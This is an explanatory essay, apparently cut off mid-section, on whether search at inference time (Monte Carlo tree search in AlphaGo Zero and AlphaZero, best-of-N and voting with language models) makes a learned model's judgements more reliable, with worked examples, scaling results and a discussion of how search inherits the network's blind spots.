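# Does search at inference time make a learned model's judgements more reliable?

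## What explicit search is, and what a more reliable judgement would mean

A trained neural network ordinarily uses what it learned in training to produce a judgement, such as a move in a game, an answer to a question or a label for an image, in a single pass. Explicit search adds a procedure at inference time, when the network is used, that generates several alternatives, evaluates them or their consequences, and chooses on that basis. Programs for chess and Go have long worked this way, and many systems built on language models now do too. On one view, search makes judgements more reliable by finding counterexamples (concrete cases that show a judgement to be wrong) that training never supplied. On another view, the network's systematic errors remain, because the same network proposes and scores whatever the search finds.

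The Go program AlphaGo Zero illustrates how much search can add. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports a tournament that included two versions of the program. The first was the bare network, which played whichever move it gave the highest probability. The second used the same network to examine continuations for five seconds before each move. In training, the program examined 1,600 continuations in about 0.4 seconds, so five seconds allows time for many thousands. The bare network was rated 3,055 Elo, a little below the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, an earlier program that had used search to beat the European champion. With search, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. Extrapolating the formula to a lead of 2,130 points gives the bare network roughly one win in 200,000, though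 nobody played enough games to check that number.

### The learned judgement

AlphaGo Zero's network takes in the board with its recent history, written s, and produces two outputs, (p, v) = f(s). The policy p gives a probability for each possible move, including the pass. The value estimate v is a number between −1 and +1 that predicts the result of the game, with +1 for a certain win. Both outputs come from a shared set of layers. When Silver and colleagues compared this design with separate networks for policy and value, sharing made move predictions slightly less accurate but reduced the error of the value estimate and raised playing strength by about 600 Elo points. Sharing also means that both outputs may be wrong together if those layers misrepresent a position.

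Which inputs the network can judge well depends on its training distribution, the range of inputs it learned from and how often each kind occurred. AlphaGo Zero trained on 29 million games against itself over about 40 days, at each point drawing positions from the most recent 500,000 games. A game could last at most 722 moves, so the whole run contained at most about 2 × 10¹⁰ positions, while Go has around 10¹⁷² possible ones. Almost every position in a new game is therefore new to the network, but it can still judge most of them well because they resemble positions from its training. An input that lacks this resemblance is out of distribution.

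Self-play produces an unrepresentative sample of possible games. The designers added some variety by having the program choose its first 30 moves at random, with probabilities set by the search, and by making random noise a quarter of the move probabilities at the start of each search. But the same program still played both sides, so a style of play it never adopts will rarely appear in its data. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, warns that training against the current version of oneself can lead to overfitting, where the player adapts to the peculiarities of its own games.

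### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search raised AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating from 3,055 to 5,185. It builds a tree of possible continuations, with the current position as the root and one branch for each move. Each pass, called a visit, extends the tree a little, and the number of visits is the usual measure of how much a game program searches. For every move a from every position s in the tree, the program stores the policy's probability, a count of visits and an average value.

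Each visit has four steps. In selection, the program starts at the root and follows the highest-scoring move at each position until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated. In expansion, it adds this position to the tree, with a branch for each legal move. In evaluation, it runs the network once on the new position to get move probabilities for the new branches and a value estimate. In backup, it carries that value back up the path, adding one to each move's count and updating each move's average value.

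The score used in selection is

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + n(s,a))

where

- Q(s,a) is the average of all values returned so far by visits that went through move a;
- P(s,a) is the probability that the policy gives to a, fixed when the position enters the tree;
- n(s,a) is the number of visits that have followed a;
- N(s) is the number of visits that have followed any move from s, so the sum of the n(s,a);
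- c is a constant that sets how strongly the search favours exploring.

The first term is larger for moves that have turned out well. The second is larger for moves with a high probability under the policy, and it shrinks as a move is visited more often. When it is the opponent's turn, the program applies the same rule from the opponent's side, so the tree contains strong replies as well as strong moves.

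A tree with two moves illustrates the rule. Suppose the policy gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B 0.2, and c is 1. All values are from the point of view of the player at the root. The network first values the position after A at +0.2, but the second visit reaches a strong reply to A, with a value of −0.6. The positions that follow B are all worth +0.3.

| Visit | √N(s) | Score of A | Score of B | Move followed | Value returned | New average |
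| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A (tie) | +0.2 | A: +0.20 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 | A | −0.6 | A: −0.20 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 0.18 | 0.28 | B | +0.3 | B: +0.30 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 0.26 | 0.47 | B | +0.3 | B: +0.30 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.43 | B | +0.3 | B: +0.30 |
| 6 | 2.24 | 0.40 | 0.41 | B | +0.3 | B: +0.30 |
| 7 | 2.45 | 0.45 | 0.40 | A | −0.5 | A: −0.30 |

Before the first visit, N(s) is zero and an untried move has an average of zero, so both moves score zero, and the tie is broken here by choosing the move with the higher probability. On the third visit the search switches from A to B. On the seventh it returns to A, even though A has the worse average, because A has had only two visits and its exploration term has grown with each visit to B. This visit also gives a poor result for A. After seven visits, A has been visited three times and B four.

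At the end of the search, the program chooses a move by visit count rather than average value. It generally plays move a with a probability proportional to n(s,a)^(1/τ), where the temperature τ controls how random the choice is. With τ = 1, the program in the example plays A with probability 43% and B with 57%, compared with the policy's original 80% and 20%. As τ approaches zero, the program plays the most visited move, which here is B.

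Programs differ in the details. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues examined it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). It starts an untried move at the average value of the position above, less a deduction, rather than at zero.

Under this rule, the search eventually visits every move to which the policy gives a nonzero probability, because √N(s) grows without limit while the bonus of a much-visited rival shrinks. Whether it does so within the time for one move depends on how much probability the policy gives that move. In the example, if the network had failed to recognise the strong reply and every position after A had come back as +0.2, the search would not have tried B until the seventh visit. A move with a probability of 0.001 is not tried until roughly 250,000 visits have been made if its rival averages +0.5.

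The other property is averaging. Monte Carlo tree search averages the evaluations below a move, whereas a classical chess program uses minimax, which backs up the single best line for both sides. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues extended AlphaGo Zero's method to other games as AlphaZero. They argue that averaging suits a neural network because the network's errors tend to cancel out over a large subtree, while minimax passes the largest error up to the root. They offer this as an explanation of AlphaZero's results but did not test it separately. The errors also have to point in different directions to cancel out, which is plausible for chance errors but less so for systematic ones.

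Some of the information in the tree comes from the rules of the game rather than the network. AlphaZero is given the complete rules and uses them to work out the position after each move, detect the end of a game, and score any finished game the search reaches. The search uses the network's policy to choose which of these positions to examine, and its value estimate to evaluate those where the game isn't over.

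### Search with language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives a probability to every possible next token. Those probabilities are its policy. The possible texts also form an implicit tree, because every unfinished text branches into all its possible continuations. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this picture to classify methods for using extra computation on an answer, mainly by whether they compare finished answers or unfinished ones.

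The simplest methods compare finished answers. The system generates N answers to the same question, with some randomness so that they differ, and picks one. In best-of-N, a scorer rates each answer and the system returns the highest-rated one. The scorer is often a learned judge, a trained model that can be wrong. For some tasks, a program can check the answers instead, for example by running candidate code.

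In majority voting, also called self-consistency, the system extracts the final answer from each text and returns the most frequent one. Hariri and colleagues prefer the name plurality voting, since the winner doesn't need a majority. If four of ten texts arrive at 12, three at 15 and the other three at three different numbers, the system returns 12. Voting needs no scorer, but a program must be able to recognise when answers are the same, which is easy for numbers and hard for essays.

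Other methods compare texts while they are still unfinished, usually after each step of reasoning. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, extends each by one step, scores the results and keeps the best. Best-first search always extends the partial solution with the highest score. Monte Carlo tree search also works here, with reasoning steps in place of moves. Ideally, a partial solution's score would be the chance that a continuation from it ends in a correct answer, which corresponds to the value estimate in Go. In practice, the score may come from a model trained to predict that chance or to grade single steps. If the system can tell which completions are correct, it can instead complete the partial solution several times and count the successes.

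Scoring partial solutions can save a lot of computation if the scores are good, because the system stops exploring hopeless branches. But Hariri and colleagues point out that if no surviving branch leads to the correct answer, later computation can't recover it. Discarding a branch is safe only when the test proves that every completion of it must fail, and learned scores generally don't prove this. Beam search discards branches anyway, whereas the selection rule above only lowers a move's priority.

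Reasoning also differs from board games in a way that remains whatever method is used. In Go, the rules determine exactly which position follows a move, whereas a step in an argument only adds a sentence to the text, and nothing in the procedure ensures that the sentence follows from what came before.

A long chain of thought is the borderline case. Developers train many recent language models, often by reinforcement learning, to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In this text, a model can propose an approach, test it, reject it and go back to try another, so the content may look very much like search. Hariri and colleagues nevertheless put long chains of thought in a separate class, because at every step there is at most one unfinished text, and extra computation can only extend, revise or end it. One network writes the proposal, the test and the decision to turn back,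 all by predicting the next token.

A single long chain of thought lacks the separate procedure that explicit search requires. A tree search keeps a count for each alternative and returns to neglected ones by a fixed rule, as it returned to A on the seventh visit. A chain of thought has no such rule, so the model can recover from an early misconception only by revising its own text. Some methods intervene from outside, for instance by suppressing the token that would end the text to make the model continue, but this lengthens the chain without creating a competing branch. A single long chain therefore falls outside the definition of explicit search, though it may bring some of the same benefits. A system that draws several long chains and takes a vote among them meets the definition.

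### Search in training and search at inference

Search can also serve to produce training data, and it is easy to confuse this with its use at inference. AlphaGo Zero does both. During training the program plays against itself and runs a search before every move. It then adjusts the network so that the policy p comes closer to π, the move probabilities that the search arrived at, and the value v comes closer to z, the actual result of the game. The quantity it minimises is

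(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

The first term measures the error of the value estimate. The second is smallest when the policy matches the search, and the third, weighted by λ, discourages large parameters θ. The improved network then guides the next round of searches, and the cycle repeats. The general method, in which a network learns from the searches it guides, is called expert iteration.

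In the two-move example, training would push the policy from 80% and 20% towards 43% and 57%, so the network would give B more weight in similar positions before any search began. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes this as the central opportunity when computing power is scarce. It also cautions that searches that use little computing power and mostly repeat the network's initial preference yield many positions but little new information about which moves are good.

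According to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), search in this cycle improves the policy as long as the value estimates it relies on are accurate enough. Those estimates are harder to train than the policy, because each position in a game supplies its own search probabilities to learn from, while all the positions in that game share one result.

AlphaGo Zero's network learned from no human games, but it was trained on the results of millions of searches. Its rating of 3,055 without search at inference therefore does not show what learning achieves without search. The gap between that rating and 5,185 with search measures only what further search adds at inference.

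Search is also set up differently in training and at inference. In training for chess, each AlphaZero search ran to 800 visits and took about 40 milliseconds, with noise added to encourage variety. In its match against the chess program Stockfish, AlphaZero had a minute for each move, about 1,500 times as long, and always played the most visited move. Whether search makes a judgement more reliable at inference is a question about this second setting. The network's parameters are fixed there, so whatever the search finds, the network will judge the same position the same way in another game.

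### Three senses of "more reliable"

A model's judgements can become more reliable on average, meaning that it makes fewer errors on inputs drawn from a stated distribution, usually one that resembles the training data. Whether they have improved depends on both the distribution and the measure used. Silver and colleagues trained a second Go network on human games, and it predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-taught network did (54.3% against 49.0% for networks of equal size), but the self-taught player still won when both used search. Elo ratings are also averages, and AlphaGo Zero's 2,130 points came from games against other Go programs, none of which had been built to exploit its weaknesses.

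Judgements can also become more reliable out of distribution, with fewer errors on inputs unlike those in training. The error rate is again an average, but over a different population of inputs. Such a claim means little until someone specifies how these inputs differ from the training inputs.

Finally, a judgement can become more reliable in the worst case, on inputs that somebody has chosen to make the system fail. How often such inputs occur in ordinary use then doesn't matter. A successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, but the system may still have one if the attack fails, because the attacker may not have looked hard enough.

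An invented example shows how much a program's reliability can depend on which positions it meets. A program faces 1,000 equally common kinds of position and, without search, misjudges 100 of them. In 90 of these it has overlooked a reply two moves ahead, and search corrects the error by finding the reply. In the other 10 the network misreads a certain formation of stones, and it repeats the mistake in every position the search examines. Those 10 are a blind spot, a class of inputs on which the judgement is systematically wrong. Search therefore cuts the error rate from 10% to 1%. But in a new population where these 10 kinds made up half of all positions, the program would be wrong half the time even with search, and an opponent who knew how to steer the game into one of them could cause an error by doing so.

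| | Errors without search | Errors with search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual mix of positions | 10% | 1% |
| New mix, half from the blind spot | about 55% | 50% |
| Opponent who steers into the blind spot | 100% | 100% |

Search removes nine errors in ten by the measure in the first row but changes nothing by the measure in the last, and someone who tested the program only on the usual mix would not find this out. The numbers depend on the assumption that search fixes none of the 10. If it fixed them all, every row would improve, but if it fixed nine, the opponent would only need to find the one that remained.

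Wang and colleagues trained an opponent of this kind against KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that searched deeply enough to be superhuman, although amateurs can beat the opponent.

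## The argument that search supplies evidence missing from training

The attack on KataGo tested the worst case. The argument for search begins with a more common kind of error, such as the 90 misjudged positions in the invented example, where the network had overlooked a reply two moves ahead. The network judges a new position by its resemblance to positions from training, and the resemblance can mislead. Search plays the position forward and so obtains evidence about this particular case. The argument has four premises:

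1. The search can generate true consequences of a choice.
2. Within its budget, it reaches the consequence that matters.
3. The model judges that consequence better than it judged the original position.
4. The result returns to the original choice intact.

Search improves the judgement when all four conditions hold. They may hold for one position and fail for the next, so the overall benefit depends on how often all four hold at once.

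### A worked example

A chess position illustrates the premises. White has a king on h2, a queen on c4, a rook on a1, a knight on h6 and pawns on g2 and h3. Black, who is to move, has a king on h8, a queen on b2, a rook on f8 and pawns on g7 and h7. Suppose the judgement at a glance is a count of material, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a knight and 1 for a pawn. Black is three points behind but can take the undefended rook on a1 and go two points ahead.

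| Move | Black's lead in material | Legal replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black's queen takes the rook on a1 | +2 | many |
| White's queen goes to g8, check | +2 | one |
| Black's rook takes the queen | +11 | many |
| White's knight goes to f7, check | +11 | none: checkmate |

Black's king can't take the queen on g8, because the knight protects it, so the rook must take it. The rook then occupies the king's only free square, and the knight gives mate. Judging the position three moves after the capture takes no skill. Black should have taken the knight with the pawn on g7, which prevents the mate and leaves material level.

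A trained network would probably recognise this pattern, known as a smothered mate, so the material count stands in for whatever a particular network gets wrong. The count is most wrong one move before the end, when it gives Black a lead of 11 points. A search that stopped there would have made the losing capture look even better than it did before the search.

### What each premise requires

To generate true consequences, a program needs a correct account of what follows from each action. The rules of chess provide one. They don't predict which reply the opponent will choose, but refuting a move only takes a strong legal reply. A program that has to learn how its environment behaves may not have a correct account. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019) discusses learned models that output the average of the possible next states. If a ball is equally likely to roll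 left or right, such a model may place it in the middle, where it never goes, and any further steps start from an impossible situation.

Search can easily reach the consequence that matters when it is only a few moves away. At about 30 legal moves a turn, a chess position has some 27,000 continuations of three moves, and a program can examine them all, including the queen sacrifice. A selective search might not reach the sacrifice in time if its policy gives a low probability to moves that lose the queen. Distance is a bigger problem in Go. Silver, Sutton and Müller (2008), in *Sample-Based Learning and Search with Permanent and Transient Memories*, note that the consequences of a Go move may not appear for tens or even hundreds of moves. A program cannot examine every continuation that far ahead, so it has to follow a few lines a long way or evaluate positions before the consequences appear.

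The argument assumes that positions become easier to judge as the search goes deeper. This is clearest at the end of a game, where the rules determine the result, but it is often true earlier too. For example, a material count is untrustworthy in the middle of a series of captures but fairly trustworthy once the captures have finished. Some positions, however, become harder to judge as the search goes deeper.

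How much a search result changes a move's value depends on how the program combines evaluations. Suppose the first 99 visits below a move all return +0.5 and the next finds a forced loss, worth −1. Minimax would immediately lower the move's value to −1. An average falls only to +0.485, and the search needs 50 visits to the losing line before the average drops below zero. It will normally make those visits if it has time, since the selection rule now favours the refuting reply on the opponent's turn. If time runs out first, the program may play the losing move even though its search found the refutation.

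### Why one refutation outweighs many favourable lines

Judging a move good means claiming that the player will have an adequate answer to every possible reply. A single reply with no adequate answer makes that claim false, however confident the judgement was. A favourable line shows only that the player can answer the reply it contains, so the claim remains open while any reply is unexamined. Karl Popper made the same point about scientific hypotheses, which can still turn out false after any amount of confirming evidence.

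However, a refutation is sound only if it works against every answer the player could give, so proving one takes more than one line of play. Suppose that each side has 30 legal moves and the outcome is settled three moves after the one being examined. To prove a refutation, the search needs one reply, all 30 answers to it, and one follow-up to each, which makes 30 lines. To prove that no refutation exists within those three moves, it needs all 30 replies, one answer to each, and all 30 follow-ups to each answer, which makes 900. Over four moves, both proofs take 900 lines. A complete defence is therefore as conclusive as a complete refutation and does not always take more lines to prove, but a handful of favourable lines proves neither.

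Refutations are often short because they consist of forcing moves. White's check on g8 left Black one legal reply, so the whole proof was a single line. Correcting the opposite mistake, judging a good move to be bad, can be harder because White needs a win against every reply. The queen sacrifice looks terrible for White, but it was easy to vindicate because Black had only one reply. If a quiet move allows 30 replies, search must examine many more lines before it can correct the initial judgement.

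A refutation is also only as reliable as the evaluation of its final position. Checkmate is conclusive under the rules of chess, just as a proof checker's result is in mathematics. But if the line ends in a position that the network values at −0.9, the refutation depends on a second learned judgement, which may be the mistaken one rather than the first.

### Chess masters and their own plans

In *Chess Masters' Hypothesis Testing*, Cowley and Byrne (2004) tested whether strong human players look for refutations of their own plans. They compared five masters with five experienced novices from the Irish Chess Union. The players thought aloud while choosing a move in each of three unfamiliar middlegame positions, with three minutes per position. Afterwards they rated each line they had considered as good, bad or neutral for them. The chess program Fritz 8 then evaluated the final position of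 every line in which the player had stated all the moves, about half of the total.

Cowley and Byrne counted a line as a falsification when the player and the program both rated it bad for the player, and as confirmation bias when the player rated it good but the program rated it bad. Masters averaged 3.2 falsifications and novices 1.2. Novices averaged 2.6 instances of confirmation bias and masters 1.6, but this difference was not statistically reliable.

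The evidence that masters falsify more is weak. The reported p-value of 0.039 comes from a one-tailed test on ten people, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.08. The measure also combines looking for refutations with judging positions accurately. Masters agreed with the program on an average of 6.6 lines and novices on 2.4, and in both groups about half of those lines were falsifications (3.2 of 6.6 and 1.2 of 2.4). The masters' extra falsifications could therefore come entirely from better judgement rather than a greater tendency to look for refutations.

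This matters for the argument about search because it suggests that finding counterexamples depends on the same expertise as the original judgement. Cowley and Byrne proposed a test of how far it does. Their participants had also seen positions with randomly placed pieces, where the patterns a master knows are of little use. If falsification relies on knowledge of chess, masters should falsify less in those positions than in normal ones. They might still falsify more than novices if they have also developed a general habit of looking for refutations.

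### Search as learning from simulated experience

Search can also be described as a form of planning in reinforcement learning. Lecture slides by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in use at McGill University (2026), define planning as any computation that uses a model to create or improve a policy. A model is anything that predicts how the environment will respond to an action. The program uses the model to simulate experience and updates its value estimates from that, much as a learner would from real experience. If the model is wrong, planning will still find a policy that is good for the model, but not necessarily for the world.

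Dyna-2, the design that Silver, Sutton and Müller tested on Go with a 9×9 board, puts this into practice. It estimates the value of a move a in position s from two sets of weights:

Q̄(s,a) = φ(s,a)·θ + φ̄(s,a)·θ̄

The features φ and φ̄ record which small patterns of stones appear on the board after the move. The weights θ form a permanent memory, which the program learned from 100,000 games against itself. The weights θ̄ form a transient memory, which starts at zero in each new game and changes only during search. (For Go, the program also converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1, as an estimate of the chance of winning.)

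Before each move, the program plays out complete games from the current position, almost 2,000 a second. After every simulated move it compares its estimate with the next one:

δ = r + Q̄(s′,a′) − Q̄(s,a)

where r is the reward, which in Go comes from the final result, and s′ and a′ are the next position and move. If δ is positive, the first estimate was too low, and the program raises the transient weights that contributed to it. If δ is negative, it lowers them. The permanent weights stay as they are, so the transient ones learn a correction that applies to the situation on the board.

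Silver, Sutton and Müller illustrate this with the empty triangle, a bent group of three stones that Go players normally regard as inefficient. The permanent memory learns to give it a low value, which is correct for most games. But in one of their positions the empty triangle is the right shape, and the transient memory can learn this from simulations that start there.

The experiments suggest that such corrections help considerably. With the permanent memory alone, the program won 5% of its games against GnuGo, a standard opponent. With the transient memory alone, it did slightly better than UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search that began every move with no knowledge of Go. With both, it did significantly better than UCT. Both memories used the same features, none larger than a 3×3 square, so the gain did not come from a richer representation of the board. Using only these features also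 limits both memories to what combinations of such small patterns can express.

Monte Carlo tree search is a special case of Dyna-2 in which the transient memory keeps a separate entry for every position and move. In AlphaZero, this memory is the tree of visit counts and averages, used alongside a fixed network. Because the entries are separate, a discovery in one branch doesn't carry over to similar positions elsewhere in the tree. Silver, Sutton and Müller show a position where White threatens to cut Black's stones apart in two places. Dyna-2 can learn once that Black must answer a cut by connecting and apply this throughout the search, but UCT has to relearn it in each continuation.

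Search therefore widens the experience behind a decision by having the program consider positions that may never have occurred in training, with frequencies that suit the current decision. Silver, Sutton and Müller call these frequencies the search distribution, as opposed to the learning distribution of real play. When a simulated game runs to its end, the rules determine its result, so the program also gains new examples with correct answers. But the simulations add no facts that the rules and the current position didn't already imply. In the chess example, the mate on f7 already followed from the position, and search found it before Black had to choose a move.

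### How much strength search adds

AlphaGo Zero's rise from 3,055 to 5,185 Elo shows the combined effect of all four premises, averaged over its games in one tournament. Silver and colleagues also report that search was slow to help with ladders, which are capturing sequences that may run across the whole board. Ladders are among the first things human players learn, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in training, even though it searched before every move. Silver and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it. Perhaps the early policy spread its 1,600 visits too thinly to follow a ladder across the board, in which case the search lacked reach.

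Noam Brown, who worked on the first program to beat top professionals at no-limit poker, estimated how much additional training would produce the same gain in a lecture on Stanford's *Strategic Games*. By his rule of thumb, doubling either the search or the model and its training adds about 120 Elo points. Closing a gap of around 2,000 points without search would then take about 17 doublings, or a model and training run 100,000 times as large. For the exact gap of 2,130 points, the factor would be about 220,000.

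Brown had earlier found a similar figure in poker. His programs used precomputed strategies that grouped similar situations, and he measured a strategy's size by its number of groups. A hundredfold increase in size roughly halved a strategy's exploitability, the amount it would lose to the best possible opponent. Adding search cut exploitability by a factor of seven, which he estimated was equivalent to making the strategy 100,000 times as large. Exploitability measures the worst case, so this result goes beyond average strength. The early search also ran to the end of the game, where the rules determine who wins, so it didn't rely on a learned evaluation of earlier positions.

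In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured the trade-off between training and search in Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saving copies during training. Every search in training examined 64 positions. For the test on the 9×9 board, he varied the number from 1 to 512 and recorded each saved model's Elo rating. Larger searches raised the ratings substantially, though the gains eventually levelled off.

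Each tenfold increase in training compute let a player search about one-fifteenth as many positions at test time without losing strength. A player that needs 512 positions per search would therefore need about 34 with ten times the training compute, and two or three with a hundred times. No further reduction is possible once the search is down to a single position. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) reanalyses the data for one of these networks and notes that all of the variation along its curve comes from search at test time, since search during training was fixed at 64 positions.

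The result surprised Jones because search at test time uses far less compute than training. A 512-position search with the network in that reanalysis takes about two billion operations, whereas the largest training runs on the 9×9 board used around 10¹⁷. His explanation is that search has to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve choices across the whole distribution of positions. This explanation supports the argument for search but also limits it. If more training can replace search at a steady rate, much of the evidence that search supplies is missing only because training hasn't yet gone far enough.

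Jones's figures also show how uncertain Brown's estimate is. In Hex, ten times the training compute added about 500 Elo points. At that rate, AlphaGo Zero's gap of 2,130 points would correspond to roughly 18,000 times the training, not Brown's 100,000. Both estimates are long extrapolations, and the lower one also assumes that Go scales like Hex. But *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that earlier work found similarly regular gains from training compute in Connect Four and Pentago.

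### Strong chess without search

If training can replace search, a sufficiently well-trained network should play well without it. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested this with chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They then trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, the network scores every legal move and picks the one with the highest score.

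The largest network reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against humans on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, close to the 95.6% that AlphaZero solved with search. The network compares alternatives by scoring every legal move, so it is a borderline case of explicit search as defined here. But it never examines the opponent's replies, which could refute a move.

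Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the same type. Each program played with its policy alone, with its value estimate alone, and with a search of 400 visits.

| Program | Policy alone | Value estimate alone | With search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

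The new network scored 2,299 on the same scale, and Stockfish scored 2,711 with the time limit it had when producing the training data. (The Lichess figure of 2,895 comes from a different pool of players, and Ruoss and colleagues warn against comparing the two scales.) Even a small search added at least 440 points to the better searchless version of either program. Comparisons within each program are the most informative because the programs differ in training, size and input.

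The searchless network's remaining weaknesses fit the argument for search. A chess master who reviewed its games found occasional tactical mistakes. The network also had trouble finishing won games. Its training data gave every forced mate a winning chance of 100%, whether it took three moves or ten, so the network could switch from one winning plan to another without completing any. When its top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish agreed that they were winning, the designers let Stockfish choose among them. The rating of 2,895 therefore includes some help from Stockfish's search in finishing won games.

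Another weakness was that the network received only the current position, so it couldn't tell when a move would cause a draw by repetition, which occurs when the same position arises three times. The designers added a check of whether each possible next move would trigger this rule, and treated any such move as a draw. This is a search one move deep that uses the rules to determine the result. It detected immediate repetitions, but not whether an opponent would be able to force one later.

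The network learned from the results of earlier search, equivalent to 8,864 days of Stockfish's time, but it did more than memorise them. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data, and it solved far more than that, so it had learned regularities in Stockfish's evaluations that carried over to new positions. Still, the result doesn't show that learning can do without search altogether. AlphaZero's and Leela's networks also learned from games played with search, and Brown says in the Stanford lecture that without search during training, AlphaGo Zero "wouldn't even get off the ground".

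The table from Ruoss and colleagues includes one player that was trained differently, the language model GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which learned to predict text. It solved 66.5% of the puzzles and was rated 1,755 against other programs on Lichess, where the 270-million-parameter network was rated 2,299. The two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of learning from search.

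Networks that play without search have since improved. Ruoss and colleagues cite a report by Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team on ChessFormer, whose networks outperform those of Ruoss and colleagues at a comparable size with less computation. These results don't suggest a fixed limit on what a network can learn. However, the network learns a general lesson from past searches and still has to apply it to a new position in one step. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* notes that a policy trained on data from planning can still be brittle on experience outside its training distribution.

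Search can also add to a policy that did not learn from a search program. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* describes an agent that plays a no-negotiation version of Diplomacy, a seven-player game of shifting alliances. The agent learns its policy from human games, then looks one step ahead at each turn to improve on that policy. The human players presumably thought ahead before they moved, but the training data did not come from tree search.

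### Sutton and Brown on search

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) gives the best-known general case for search. He argues that across 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing amounts of computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. He names search and learning as the two general methods that seem to scale without limit. His main example of search is the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, in which learning played little part. In Go, he credits both search and learning from self-play.

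Sutton's essay compares search and learning with handcrafted knowledge, but it doesn't address whether one corrects the other's mistakes. The 1997 program shows that search can produce great strength without learned evaluation, but a program whose evaluation comes from training is a different case. The essay does support the expectation that search will go further with more computation. Of the four premises, this most supports the one about reach.

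Brown draws on Sutton's essay and uses "search" more broadly. In the Stanford lecture he describes it as the ability to use more computation at test time to get better performance, and he considers chain of thought similar. In Imbue's interview *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), he expected "huge, huge gains" from a general way of doing this for language models. He also acknowledged that the successful methods in poker and Go were specific to their domains. This was partly because the rules of those games determined the consequences of each move, and a general method for language could not assume it would have such rules.

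*RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026) later identifies the missing method as reasoning models, which scale computation at inference as well as in training. According to the notes to Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, another interview with Brown, one unit of test-time compute is equivalent to a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase in model size, and this became possible only after GPT-4. If so, extra computation helps only when the model is already good enough to use what it generates, which is close to the premise about judgement.

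Brown told Imbue that human poker players adapt and are good at finding weaknesses. His team therefore aimed for an equilibrium strategy, which opponents couldn't beat even if they knew it in full.

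## The argument that search inherits the model's blind spots

The network that misjudges a position in a single pass also guides the search, so the search may mostly repeat the network's judgement rather than test it. Search may therefore leave many errors uncorrected, and an opponent who looks for weaknesses benefits from each one.

The network could pass on its errors in three ways:

- The policy decides which lines the search examines, so a decisive move with a low probability may go unexamined.
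- The value estimate decides how those lines score, so the search may reach the decisive line and misjudge it.
- The internal representation decides which differences between positions can affect the outputs at all, so two positions that need different moves may get the same answer.

The network's frame consists of what it tends to propose, what it scores as good and what it can represent. Testing these separately is useful because a larger search can overcome a low probability that the network gives to an option, but a wrong value may stay wrong however many visits the search makes.

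### Which moves the search examines

Under the selection rule, an untried move gets a bonus of c·P·√N, where P is its probability under the policy and N is the number of visits so far. If the move starts 0.2 behind its rival, the search first tries it when this bonus reaches 0.2, after about (0.2/(c·P))² visits. With c = 1, this takes about 400 visits if the move's probability is 0.01 and about 40,000 if it is 0.001. (The rival's own small bonus increases the first figure to about 580.) A search of 800 visits, the size AlphaZero used in training, would not try such a move if its probability were below about 0.7%.

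Programs don't keep c at 1. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), c starts at 1.25 and grows slowly with the number of visits. For the same gap of 0.2, this would cut the wait at a probability of 0.001 to roughly 13,000 visits.

Defenders of search can reply that the rule never permanently excludes a move with a nonzero probability, and that in two-player games the search's values eventually converge on the correct ones. During training, AlphaZero also adds random noise to the move probabilities at the root, which helps the search try unlikely moves sooner. Spread evenly over 30 legal moves, the noise would raise a probability of 0.001 to about 0.009, and the search would try the move after about 490 visits instead of 40,000. If the move turns out well, training then raises its probability for later games.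 But the noise affects only the first move of each line, so it doesn't help the search find an overlooked reply, and it is meant for training rather than match play.

The first visit to the move also provides little evidence, because it returns only the network's value for the position just after the move. If that value leaves the move 0.2 behind, the search won't try it again until its bonus has grown enough to close the gap. Each visit also shrinks the bonus, so the kth visit comes after about k² times as many total visits as the first. Suppose the move is good only because of a follow-up that also has a probability of 0.01 and also appears to be 0.2 behind. The search must go through the first move about 400 times before it tries the follow-up, which takes about 400 × 400², or 64 million, visits from the root. At 20,000 visits a second, the pace of AlphaZero's chess searches in training,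 the search tries the first move after a fiftieth of a second and the follow-up after almost an hour. If the line depended on a third such move, the search would take more than two million years to try it.

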